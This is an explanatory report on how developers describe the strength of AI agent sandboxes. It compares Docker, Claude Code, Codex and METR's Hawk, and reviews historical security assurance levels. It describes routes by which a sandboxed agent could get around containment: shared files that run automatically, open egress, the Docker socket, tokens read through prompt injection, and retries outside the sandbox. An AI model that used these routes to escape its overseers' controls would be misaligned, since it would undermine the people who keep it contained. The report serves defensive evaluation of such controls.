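# Honest claims about containment strength for AI agent runtimes

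## What an agent runtime isolates and what a containment claim says

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files, installing packages or fetching web pages. The agent runtime is the environment where those commands and tools run, including its files, network access and credentials. Developers usually call their runtimes "isolated" or "sandboxed". A sandbox is an environment that should limit what the code inside it can reach.

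Agents need a sandbox because they may obey hostile instructions planted in a web page or file (a prompt injection), or install malware under a package name that the model made up. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for Apple computers, reports an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% of whom ran them in a sandbox. Those who do use a sandbox often have little besides the developer's description to judge it by. A containment claim is a statement of what a runtime stops, against which adversary, in which configuration and on what evidence, though a claim such as "Our agent runs in a sandbox" leaves most of this out.

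### Where the model runs and where the command runs

A language model can propose a command in the text it produces, but it cannot run the command itself. *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, AI Engineer's guide for practitioners, explains that other software has to interpret the proposal and carry it out. This software, usually called the harness, passes the command to the place where commands run, collects the output and returns it to the model as text. The cycle then starts again.

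At least three parts of an agent system can run in different places. The model usually runs on its developer's servers. The harness may run on the user's laptop or in a data centre. The commands may run beside the harness or in their own sandbox, which does not restrict the harness. For example, the built-in sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restricts only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the agent's file-editing tools, its connectors to outside services and its hooks (scripts that run at set moments) still run directly on the host, meaning the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. Other setups of Claude Code put the whole process inside a sandbox. Two people who both say they run Claude Code "in a sandbox" may therefore have quite different arrangements.

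Once a command runs, it may be able to reach the host, the user's files, the network, any exposed credentials, and, on a shared server, other customers' workloads. Prasakis sorts these routes by direction. The "south" boundary lies between the sandbox and the host, and protects the host from malware and file deletion. The "north" boundary lies between the sandbox and every other machine. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from the agent. Traffic that leaves the sandbox for other systems is called egress. Each point at which the system should stop the agent from reaching something is a boundary, and an escape occurs when sandboxed code reaches something a boundary should have blocked. A runtime has several boundaries, and they can differ greatly in strength.

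### The mechanisms and what has to fail

Most discussion of isolation concerns the boundary with the host. The central software at that boundary is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. Programs open files, start other programs and send data by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), and a flaw in the code that handles any of them may give an attacker control of the machine. The mechanisms below differ mainly in which software handles those calls.

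Operating-system process restrictions are the lightest form of isolation. The command runs as an ordinary process on the host, and the host's kernel refuses some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp blocks chosen system calls and Landlock limits access to files and network ports; macOS has Seatbelt. Several well-known coding agents, including Cursor, work this way. An escape requires either a gap in the rules or a flaw in how the host's kernel handles a permitted call. gVisor's developers, who build a rival mechanism, describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and presents the filter as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

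A container is a group of processes with its own process list, file tree and network interfaces, but it shares the host's kernel with every other container on the machine. Docker's default settings block some 40 to 50 system calls, by shayon.dev's count, and the rest go straight to that kernel. Filters can be tighter, but a strict one breaks ordinary software. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020), which describes how Amazon isolates its customers' code, cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needed 224 different system calls to run without problems.

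Code can escape a container through a flaw in the host's kernel or in the container runtime, the program that sets the container up. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* points out that the runtime often runs with high privileges on the host. In January 2024, a flaw in runc, the standard container runtime, became public. runc had left a file handle open, and code in a container could use it to reach the host's files even though the kernel was separating the file trees correctly.

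A user-space kernel is a program that runs like an ordinary application and answers the sandboxed code's system calls in place of the host's kernel. gVisor is the best-known example. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in the programming language Go and passes no call straight through to the host. When the Sentry itself needs the host, it uses a restricted set of about 70 host calls. An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in the Sentry and then a second one in the host's kernel that can be reached through those calls. The two share no code, so one bug is unlikely to work against both. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* treats a break into the Sentry alone as a notable bug and not as an escape.

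A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The hypervisor, which on Linux is the part of the host kernel called KVM, uses processor features to isolate the virtual machine from the host. A second program, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the disk and network card that the guest kernel expects to find. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or the processor to get out. Amazon's engineers kept their monitor, Firecracker, small so that attackers would have less code to target. In 2020 it had about 50,000 lines of code and emulated only a handful of devices. They also restricted the monitor to 24 system calls in case an attacker took it over.

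Full virtual machines depend on the same components as microVMs, but those components contain more code. QEMU, the usual monitor for full machines on Linux, had over 1.4 million lines when Agache and colleagues made the comparison, and could emulate more than 40 kinds of device. KVM adds another 120,000 lines for both full machines and microVMs. Full machines also tend to come with conveniences such as shared disks and a shared clipboard. "Full" describes how much of a computer the guest gets, and on this evidence it is no reason to expect a stronger boundary than a microVM's, though lines of code are only a rough guide to how many flaws the software might contain.

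None of the five does much against side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from the traces it leaves on shared hardware, such as small differences in timing. gVisor's developers say they leave these attacks to the host's kernel and the hardware. Amazon's engineers had listed protection against covert channels as a goal for Firecracker. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) tested this and found that Firecracker itself adds no protection against attacks on the processor's internals. Any protection comes from the host and guest kernels and the processor's microcode.

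### What the mechanism's name leaves open

A runtime's place in the list above is not enough to grade its strength. Few people would dispute that a microVM is a stronger barrier than a plain container, other things being equal, but often they are not. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that using virtualization hardware in itself makes a system more or less secure, since much depends on which parts of the host the virtual machine can still access. Prasakis, who chose microVMs for SideKernel, ranks them above containers but declines to rank them against Seatbelt until someone states the threat model. The word "sandbox" is even less informative, since it covers several kinds of isolation. Of the 22 sandboxes in Prasakis's comparison, twelve give the agent a separate kernel, seven share the host's, and the other three use a language runtime or a mixture.

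More basically, an agent doesn't need to break a boundary if it can go around it. The documentation for Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, openly describes an example. Each sandbox is a microVM with its own Linux kernel, and Docker counts five layers of isolation around it. But in what Docker calls direct mode, the agent works on the same project folder that the user sees on the host. That folder can contain files that run automatically, and Docker's examples include Git hooks (scripts that run when a programmer saves a version) and the configuration of automated builds. An agent that changes such a file may later get its code to run outside the microVM, even if the hypervisor works correctly.

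The same product has two safer arrangements. In clone mode, the microVM gets the folder read-only and the agent works on a private copy; its edits reach the host only when the user fetches them. From version 0.42.0 of the command-line tool, Docker also lets users leave the folder out. Even then, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, other host resources remain reachable if the user has configured them separately. Whether an agent can alter the user's files therefore has a different answer in each of the three arrangements, although the product and mechanism are the same.

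Credentials raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the first design of the company's hosted agent service, which kept access tokens in the same container as the code that the model wrote. An attacker could get the tokens without escaping the container, by using a prompt injection to make the model read its own environment, and could then start new sessions free of the original restrictions. The company's engineers later moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For many services, a proxy outside the sandbox now adds the credential to each request, and Docker does much the same with the keys to online services. This prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse, so an agent that can push code to a repository this way can still push bad code.

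If the sandbox allows egress, an agent that cannot leave its microVM can still send everything it can read to any address it can contact, which is why shayon.dev calls the isolation of computation "only half the problem". Anthropic warns its users that any approach that allows egress can leak data. The Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker on the host, is a less obvious opening. Anyone who can use it effectively controls the host, and some developers give their agents access because the agents need to build containers. gVisor's developers reasonably do not count this as a flaw in gVisor, since the person who configured the sandbox opened the channel, but it still lets an agent take over the user's machine.

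### The six parts of a containment claim

The advice in AI Engineer's guide is to write enforceable claims and not a technology label. Its authors propose a contract that names the protected assets, the permitted effects, the boundary, the components that must work correctly, and the assumptions that remain. That is a good scheme for someone who is building a sandbox. A buyer, an auditor or a regulator who has to judge one from outside needs a few things more, chiefly who the attacker is and when the statement was true. A usable containment claim has six parts:

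1. What is protected. Host files, data inside the sandbox, credentials, other customers' workloads and outside systems all need separate mention, because a runtime may protect one and expose the next.
2. The adversary model, which is the assumption about who or what tries to cross the boundary, and with what skill, access and budget.
3. The boundary at which the system stops the adversary, and the components that must hold for it to do so.
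4. The version and configuration, including shared folders, permitted network destinations and any option that weakens the defaults.
5. The evidence, which may be anything from the developer's word to an outside test or a mathematical proof, and which can carry a grade for its kind.
6. The date on which the evidence was current.

The second part, the assumed adversary, is the easiest to leave out and may matter most. gVisor's developers grade attackers by starting position, from someone who can only send network traffic into the sandbox, through someone with full privileges inside it, to someone who controls its configuration or the host. Reading a host file from inside the sandbox counts as a vulnerability if the attacker is in the middle of that scale, but as expected behaviour if the attacker could choose which folders to share. Prasakis treats the agent as a fully privileged adversary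 inside the sandbox, whatever turned it hostile. On shayon.dev's reading, the makers of many desktop coding tools instead assume an agent that is mostly helpful but occasionally careless. Seatbelt or Landlock may work very well against carelessness but fail against a determined attacker.

Take a sentence of the kind that appears in product descriptions, "the agent runs in an isolated container", and go through the parts.

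| Part | What the sentence leaves unsaid |
|---|---|
| What is protected | Whether it is the host, the user's files, the credentials, the data in the container or other customers |
| Adversary model | Whether the opponent is a careless agent, an agent under prompt injection or a skilled attacker with full privileges in the container |
| Boundary | Which kernel answers the system calls, whether egress is open, and whether "the agent" includes the harness and its file tools or only shell commands |
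| Version and configuration | Which releases of the runtime and the kernel are in use, which folders and sockets the container shares, and whether it runs in privileged mode, which removes most of Docker's restrictions |
| Evidence | Whether anyone has tested the arrangement, and who |
| Date | When the sentence was last true |

The word "container" is less precise than it looks. Agache and colleagues remark that people use it both for a way of packaging software and for the usual Linux method of running the package. gVisor runs containers behind a user-space kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that Kata Containers puts each container in a lightweight virtual machine. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether an escape requires one kernel flaw or two flaws in unrelated programs.

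A fuller claim can be short, as in this invented example: "As of 1 December 2026, release 3.1 with default settings and no shared folder prevents code with full privileges in the sandbox from reading or changing host files. An outside firm tried for four weeks and did not succeed. We do not restrict egress." The last sentence is unflattering, and a customer probably learns more from it than from the other two.

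### Three ways a claim can mislead

A developer can make a false containment claim without lying. Suppose a developer states that an agent cannot write outside its project folder because Landlock prevents it. Landlock's protections depend on the host's kernel version. The sample code in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) follows what Salaün calls a best-effort approach. It drops any protections the kernel doesn't support, and if the kernel has no Landlock at all, it prints a message and skips the restrictions without reporting an error. This is sensible for software that must run everywhere, but a developer who builds on the pattern and never checks the result may be making a claim that is true on the test machine and false on some customers' machines.

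A claim can also be true of one boundary while readers take it to be true of all. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced Claude Code's sandbox, says that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The sandbox does limit which files a shell command can change and which internet domains it can contact. But the company's documentation, as noted above, says that the file tools and connectors run outside that sandbox and warns of leaks through permitted egress. Those caveats make "fully" hard to defend. Readers may have made a similar mistake about Firecracker and side channels. Agache and colleagues wrote that no single layer could stop side-channel attacks, and listed the settings that Amazon applied on its own hosts. A customer who installs Firecracker elsewhere without those settings does not get that part of the protection.

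The third kind of claim was true when it was made but no longer is. A change of version or settings can cause this. Anthropic's older documentation describes an option that lets the Linux sandbox run inside Docker but makes it considerably weaker, so a claim about the default sandbox would no longer hold once the option was on. A more capable adversary can also make a claim false, even if the software stays the same. When Anthropic's engineers dealt with the exposed tokens, they considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions. They decided not to rely on that because it assumed limits on what the model could do with such a token, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve.

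Before a flaw in runc became public in January 2024, a developer might have said that code in a runc container could not read the host's files. In the affected versions that statement was already false, though nobody who made it in good faith could have known. The developer could instead have said that, as of a given day in 2023, no public report described a way to do it. If that statement was true then, it is still true now, but it is no longer a reason to rely on the container.

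## How developers and evaluators describe isolation today

Buyers usually first see a containment claim in a product manual or launch post. These documents are good evidence of what a developer promises and which settings exist, but weak evidence that a boundary holds, because the developer wrote them and most describe a design without reporting any attempt to break it. Readers can still check how complete the documents are, and current ones vary considerably.

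The table below compares five arrangements on the six parts of a containment claim. Docker Sandboxes and Claude Code's built-in sandbox appeared in the previous section. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes both the version that runs on a user's machine and Codex cloud, which OpenAI hosts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, runs its evaluations on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two grades of isolation, "strict" and "standard". Bubblewrap, which appears twice in the table, is a Linux tool that gives a process a restricted view of files and network.

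| Part of the claim | Docker Sandboxes | Hawk at strict | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Codex on the user's machine | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Host files, processes and Docker engine, except what the user shares; raw credentials | The machine's kernel, the cluster, other evaluations, model credentials | Files outside the working folders, against changes but mostly not against reading; access to unapproved domains | Files outside the workspace, against changes; access to the network | The user's own machine, "unrelated data", secrets used during setup |
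| Adversary model | A "compromised or runaway" agent with full control inside the microVM; no skill or budget | An agent that may be root, and task code that may bypass some checks; no skill or budget | A compromised agent; no skill or budget | Warnings about prompt injection and hostile DNS; no skill or budget | None specific to the hosted service |
| Boundary | A microVM on Docker's own new monitor, and a proxy on the host | gVisor or a microVM, and network rules; an ordinary container for GPU services that the user exempts | Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and a proxy on the host | Seatbelt, bubblewrap with seccomp, or a Windows sandbox | "Isolated" containers, kernel unstated |
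| Version and configuration | Sharing modes in detail, with one contradiction | Settings and exceptions in great detail | Settings in detail, many with version numbers; off by default | Defaults and modes in detail; on by default | No network while the agent works, unless the user allows it |
| Evidence | A description of the design | Refusal to start without a control, tests of one layer, some load tests | Steps by which users can check that it is on | A command for trying the sandbox; a link to a white paper | A link to the same white paper |
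| Date | April 2026 for the launch claims, none in the manual | None | Version numbers only | Some version numbers | None |

The configuration row is the fullest. The evidence row contains almost nothing an outsider could assess, and no developer says how skilled or well funded an attacker the boundary should withstand. AI Engineer's guide shows what a fuller evidence row might contain, because it pairs each kind of claim with a proof. For example, a developer who says that no traffic leaves the sandbox should be able to show a test in which the sandbox blocked outbound traffic.

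### "No path back to the host"

Docker launched its sandboxes with the stated goal of delivering "the strongest agent isolation in the market". In Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), a product marketing manager and a software engineer write that each session's microVM has "no path back to the host". They explain the phrase to mean that file access, network rules and secrets are fixed before the agent starts, and that the agent does not enforce them. This is sensible design, but their explanation is about who sets the rules, while most readers would take the phrase to mean that nothing gets from the microVM to the host.

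Docker's manual lists what can leave the sandbox: the edits to shared project files described earlier, connections to permitted destinations through a proxy on the host, and changes to a shared store of "skills", the instructions and scripts that agents in several sandboxes can use. Processes in the sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard, and Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting. By default, the sandbox can reach the user's SSH agent, a program on the host that holds private keys. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request signatures made with them. Even in clone mode, the sandbox can read every file in the user's repository, including password files the user never meant to share.

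Docker built each of these channels deliberately, so none is an escape. But "no path back" is not literally true of the default product, and the manual makes a much better claim. However, the manual contradicts itself about the skills store. One passage describes the store as read-only by default, while another on the same page describes agents mounting it with write access unless the user opts out. Docker warns that a sandbox with write access can alter a script that an agent in another sandbox later uses, so the default determines whether two new sandboxes are exposed to this risk. A reader would have to create a sandbox and check which default applies.

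In the launch post, Docker promises MacBook users "the same isolation guarantees" as Linux users, but the post cites no test or outside review in support. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor because Firecracker does not run on macOS or Windows. Docker's monitor is newer than Firecracker and relies on a different hypervisor on each of three operating systems. In another post, Docker cautions that Firecracker's start-up time and memory use are "Firecracker's numbers, not Docker's". The same must be true of any assurance Firecracker has earned from its small code base and years of study.

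### When the sandbox does not start

Claude Code and Codex both use operating-system process restrictions when they run on a user's machine, so a list of mechanisms would not distinguish them, but their defaults differ. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, if a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a further setting makes it exit. On native Windows it always runs them unsandboxed. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. The user or a second model normally has to approve the retry, but the mode that skips permission prompts requires no approval, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry.

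The claim "Claude Code sandboxes shell commands" is therefore safe to make only about a machine where someone has turned the sandbox on, confirmed that it started, and disabled the retry. Anthropic provides a setting for each, and suggests checking the sandbox by asking Claude to run commands that should fail.

Codex's default permissions mode automatically applies a sandbox that turns off the network and limits writing to the workspace. Under newer permission profiles, still in beta in May 2026, Codex on a Mac refuses to run a command if it cannot enforce the chosen policy. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex also refuses some policies it cannot enforce on Linux and Windows, though Windows has a fallback mode with weaker network isolation. If the Linux sandbox will not work inside a container, OpenAI tells users to configure the container to provide the isolation they need and then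 run Codex with full access. The container is then the only boundary, and the description of Codex's own sandbox no longer applies.

Anthropic has improved its description of Claude Code's sandbox over the past year. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* said that even if an attacker manipulated Claude Code through prompt injection, the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure". It said data could not reach an attacker's servers, but warned further down that code in the sandbox might get past the list of permitted domains by disguising where a connection was going. By October, Anthropic had removed the assurance, and the limitations section began by saying that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". The sandbox still used Seatbelt and bubblewrap, so the main change was in how much protection Anthropic claimed.

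Customers of hosted services cannot inspect the machine, so they depend more on the documentation. OpenAI says that secrets in Codex cloud are available only during environment setup, and that the agent then works offline by default. It describes the boundary between customers only as "isolated OpenAI-managed containers", which could mean a shared kernel or separate ones. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* is a little clearer about Claude Code's hosted sessions. Each runs in a virtual machine, and a proxy outside it holds the user's GitHub token, but Anthropic does not name the hypervisor. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who host agents themselves use isolated computers "such as virtual machines", with separate ones for users who must not share data. In its description of Codex cloud, OpenAI does not say whether the containers there follow that advice.

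### Strict and standard in METR's Hawk

Hawk starts every sandbox with no network access to the internet, other evaluations or the rest of the cluster. The person who configures an evaluation chooses an isolation level. At the standard level, which is the default unless the installation's operator has changed it, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's files determine its network access.

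Strict makes three changes. Hawk runs the containers without privileges, so an agent can be root but keeps only six of root's usual powers. The person who configured the evaluation, rather than the task, controls the network, so a task cannot grant itself access. Hawk also puts a "hardened runtime" between the sandbox and the machine's kernel, either gVisor or a microVM on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor. Users can also ask for Kata Containers. METR recommends strict for every evaluation that can run under it.

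The most useful property of strict is that Hawk refuses a run when a control is missing. It refuses if the installation has no hardened runtime, if a task asks for internet access when the configuration allows none, or if a task tries to turn its network rules off. Most of these refusals come as the evaluation starts, before the agent does anything. METR says strict "never quietly runs without one of its controls". Claude Code's default and the best-effort pattern for Landlock, by contrast, run anyway when a control is missing. A strict run that has started is therefore some evidence that its controls were on, though not that they would withstand an attack.

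Two runs set to strict can still have boundaries of quite different strength. On an installation that prefers Nitro microVMs, Hawk moves a sandbox to gVisor if it has a storage volume or is too large, and logs the reason. A user can also give a strict sandbox access to the whole internet by adding an asterisk to the list of permitted domains.

The widest gap concerns graphics processors (GPUs), which many machine-learning tasks need. None of the hardened runtimes can pass a GPU through to the sandbox, so Hawk will not run such a task at the strict setting unless the user sets an exception. Each service that uses a GPU then runs as an ordinary container, where root's six remaining powers act on the machine's own kernel. The other services in the sandbox keep their stronger runtime. METR suggests compensating by removing internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or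 using separate machines. The configuration still contains the word "strict", so a report that said only that an evaluation "ran at strict" would mislead readers about its most important boundary.

METR also warns about tools, such as web search and code execution, that some model developers run on their own servers. Hawk's runner, which sits outside the sandbox, sends the model's requests to those developers, so the sandbox's network rules do not cover what the tools do. METR tells users to treat switching one on "as granting network access" and to leave them off for high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is about the tools. An installation can reject requests for these tools in evaluations set to strict, but the restriction is optional and works only for a whole set of tasks with restricted credentials. If somebody marks a few tasks strict within a standard set, Hawk prints a warning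 but does not impose the restriction. When Hawk rejects a request, the error message omits the name of the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under evaluation may read the message.

METR comes closest to an adversary model in its instructions for operators, which tell them to "Assume task code can bypass every runner-side check". For that reason, Hawk enforces its container rules at the cluster's central control point, and METR states that the runner's own checks add no security against malicious code in the runner. METR also names remaining gaps. For example, a compromised runner with enough permissions could still change its network policies, and the Kata option has one failure that METR has never produced in testing and has no alarm to detect. Few product manuals are this frank. However, METR reports no attempt to break out of a strict sandbox, so its assurance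 about Kata, that "even a full compromise of that kernel leaves the attacker inside the VM", rests on the design.

### Scales that grade different things

Hawk's levels grade configuration. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, separates some of what Hawk combines. Its evaluation framework, Inspect, keeps the model and the test program outside the sandbox and sends individual commands in. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, announced a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes:

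- Tooling: which tools the model may use, and whether it can execute code.
- Host: how far the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the host system or compromising it.
- Network: how the sandbox controls the model's dealings with outside systems, including the internet.

The separation helps in cases such as METR's provider-run tools, where a tooling choice undoes a network restriction. The announcement does not define levels along the axes. The people responsible for each evaluation choose the settings according to its risks, and can use virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. The axes therefore also classify configuration, and the adversary is considered only when someone picks a setting. One setting may have to handle very different adversaries. UK AISI was mainly concerned at the time about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but it was increasingly running tests in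 which agents try to escape on purpose, and was researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes.

Shared Context's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* mainly grades sandboxes by their enforcement mechanisms. It scores seven layers for strength from 0 to 4: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. A score of 1 means the sandboxed code can sidestep the restriction, 2 means separate software enforces it, and 3 means the kernel enforces it. A score of 4 means the processor's virtualization features enforce it or there is nothing inside the sandbox to reach. For compute isolation, an ordinary container scores 2, gVisor and Seatbelt score 3, and a microVM scores 4. Each product gets a string of seven scores, so readers can still see an open network when the product uses a strong microVM.

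The drawback of grading by mechanism is that every microVM gets a 4 for compute isolation, whether its monitor is Firecracker or one that Docker wrote recently. The taxonomy does partly account for configuration, since any "escape hatch" limits a score to 1. Anthropic uses the same term for Claude Code's unsandboxed retry. Read literally, the rule gives the same shell sandbox a 1 with the retry available and a 3 with it disabled. Shared Context deliberately leaves out the adversary, on the ground that a sandbox limits what an agent can do whatever its reasons. That is a fair way to treat motive, but it also leaves out skill and budget, which strongly affect whether a boundary holds.

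Shared Context calls a score based only on documents and source code "preliminary" and says that scores of 3 or more ideally need hands-on testing. It gives a 1 to network controls that rely on proxy settings, because a program can ignore them and open its own connection. Someone who read only that Claude Code uses such settings would score it too low. Anthropic explains that on Linux a sandboxed command has no other route to the network, so a program that ignores the settings fails to connect.

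RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker the defences should probably stop. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote them for AI companies that need to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The first level covers amateurs, the third includes criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth covers a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The other scales do not specify an attacker. RAND's levels do not transfer directly to agent runtimes, because they describe how well an organisation keeps thieves away from its models, whereas a runtime has to contain code that is already inside. A runtime developer could still name the attacker, and would then need evidence that the boundary stops that attacker.

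### Microsoft's list of what it does not defend

Microsoft has for years published a list of the security boundaries it says it will repair, which most makers of agent runtimes have not done. It released a draft for Windows in June 2018, saying it wanted to be open with customers and security researchers about when it would fix a reported flaw (Microsoft, 2018). Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical division between areas of code and data with different levels of trust. For each boundary, it states a goal, whether it intends to fix violations, and whether it pays a bounty for reports of them.

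Microsoft decides how soon to fix a flaw by asking whether it violates the goal of a security boundary or feature and whether it is severe enough, according to gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it determines the severity of security bugs*. If either answer is no, the fix may have to wait for the next version of Windows. Threatpost counted eight boundaries in the 2018 draft of Microsoft's criteria, including the kernel, the virtual machine and AppContainer, a sandbox for applications.

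ADMIN Magazine reports that Microsoft also names components that people often mistake for boundaries. The Windows Club gives the step from administrator to kernel as an example. If a program with administrator rights takes over the Windows kernel, it has crossed no boundary that Microsoft promises to defend. By contrast, Microsoft's guide to rating flaws describes code in a virtual machine running on the host as "effectively defeating the virtualization security boundary".

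Developers of agent runtimes occasionally make similar statements. Docker tells users that the hypervisor is the isolation control, "not in-VM privilege separation", so an agent that becomes root inside its microVM has not breached the isolation boundary. METR likewise does not count the runner's own checks as an isolation control. gVisor's developers have a policy on which bugs count as escapes, which is closer to Microsoft's practice. Although a promise to repair a boundary is not evidence that it holds today, it commits the developer in advance to treating certain events as failures.

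## What certified assurance levels did and did not measure

A developer that promises to repair a boundary is still the judge of its own product. Since the 1980s, governments have run schemes in which an outside examiner inspects a product against published criteria and gives it a grade. This grade, called an assurance level, records how thoroughly the product was examined, not how much it protects. The schemes' documents mostly keep the two separate, but sellers and buyers often didn't.

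### The Orange Book's seven classes

In 1967 a US defence task force began studying how to protect classified information on computers shared by remote users. That work eventually led to the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. The Department of Defense (1985) intended it to give users a way to measure how far they could trust a system, manufacturers guidance on what to build, and purchasers criteria to put in their specifications.

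The criteria contain two kinds of requirement, features and assurance. Features are things the system does, such as checking passwords, controlling who may open a file or logging what users do. Assurance is the reason to believe that the features work, and may come from design documents, tests or, in the top class, mathematical proof. The table condenses the summary in *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions* from the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, the National Security Agency (NSA) office that rated products.

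| Class | Main features added | Main assurance added |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | None; the class for systems that fail to reach a higher one |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | Testing of the parts that matter to security |
| C2 | Individual accountability through logins and audit logs; finer control of access | More of the same |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret", with access rules that a file's owner cannot override | An informal statement of the security policy |
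| B2 | The same rules for every user and resource; stronger login checks | A formal policy model, a structured design and a search for covert channels (hidden routes by which programs can leak data) |
| B3 | Alarms for security events; recovery procedures | Security code that is tamperproof and small enough to analyse |
| A1 | None | A formal specification of the design, with proofs that it matches the policy |

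Each class includes every requirement of the class below. A buyer could therefore assume that a B2 product did more than a C2 product and had passed a harder examination. But the single scale suited shared computers holding military secrets much better than other products. The NSA's evaluators conceded that when they rated routers and firewalls, the criteria did not cover many of the mechanisms a buyer might want examined.

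A rating was not approval to use a product. Officials still had to assess each installation in its own surroundings, because the evaluators had examined the product on its own. The evaluators also warned that no product could be guaranteed "hacker proof", and that none of their classes covered hardware tampering.

### ITSEC and the Common Criteria

European governments separated security features from assurance. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC, 1991) set out a joint scheme for France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A developer could list its own features or adopt a standard set. Evaluators then assessed whether the features suited their purpose ("effectiveness") and whether the developer had built them properly ("correctness").

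The ITSEC correctness levels ran from E1 to E6, with E0 for a failure. E1 required a statement of the product's security claims, an informal description of its design, and tests. E2 added a detailed design, and E3 added the source code of the security mechanisms. E4 required a formal model of the security policy, E5 a close match between the detailed design and the code, and E6 a formal specification of the overall design. In April 1999 Windows NT 4.0 received the rating E3/F-C2, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT E3/F-C2 Evaluations* (1999). F-C2 stands for the features of the Orange Book's class C2, and E3 for the depth of the examination. The NSA's evaluators thought that the freedom to rate features and depth separately came at the expense of "more complex and less comparable ratings".

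Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US later merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, an international standard since 1999. An evaluation begins with the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration under examination. The developer writes a security target, which states the product's security functions, the assumptions about its surroundings and how deeply the developer wants it examined. For the security functions, the developer may draw on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. Governments and groups of users write most protection profiles.

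A laboratory then examines the product only against the security target. In the US scheme, the developer pays the laboratory. The government body that runs the scheme chooses validators to monitor the laboratory's work, and products that pass go on a public list.

The depth of examination is the Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL. When Windows 2000 went through the process, the levels were roughly as follows.

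| Level | What the examination adds |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification and a check of the user guidance, possible without the developer's help |
| EAL2 | Design information and test results from the developer |
| EAL3 | Tests traced to the high-level design, and checks on how the developer protects and controls its work |
| EAL4 | The detailed design, a sample of the source code and the evaluators' own analysis of vulnerabilities |
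| EAL5 | A design written partly in a precise notation, and specialist security engineering |
| EAL6 | A more systematic version of the same, for high-value assets at serious risk |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and proof, in practice only for products with a narrow security function |

None of these rows lists what the product must protect, which is specified in the security target. Jonathan Shapiro, then a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gives a deliberately silly example in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. A customer needs a program that always paints the screen black. Shapiro could write one that paints it red with very high reliability and have it evaluated at EAL4. Similarly, one agent runtime developer could submit its audit log for evaluation at EAL4 and another its runtime's separation from the host's kernel, and both could then advertise an EAL4 runtime.

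### Windows NT and the missing floppy drive

On 31 July 1995 the NSA gave Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating. The evaluation treated NT as a standalone system and left out networking. The rated hardware was two Compaq servers and a Digital workstation, according to Route Fifty's *NT critic gets audience with DOD chieftains* (1998). Someone had disabled the floppy drives on the Compaq machines that the evaluators used.

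That spring, a consultant had shown a conference audience that a person who started an NT computer from a floppy disk could read, copy and delete protected files without leaving a trace, since NT and its controls never ran. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports that a contractor for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) examined the same weakness in June and concluded that NT could not provide the required C2 features because of it. The NSA replied that a system could get a C2 rating only if its software and hardware together prevented unauthorised starts from a floppy. The two statements are compatible because the NSA had rated NT on computers without a usable floppy drive, while the contractor was considering the computers that people actually had.

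DISA went ahead with plans to install NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes. Its chief information officer said she did not know of the contractor's conclusions. Asked about the weakness, she said that her agency looked to the NSA on such matters, and "they have just certified Windows NT as a C2 system". Some of the critics in Route Fifty's article had ties to companies that sold add-on cards to fix the problem, which is a reason to discount their alarm a little. But the head of Microsoft's certification team agreed that a smart user could certainly bypass NT's security features, and said that administrators had to control access to the drive, the power switch and the case.

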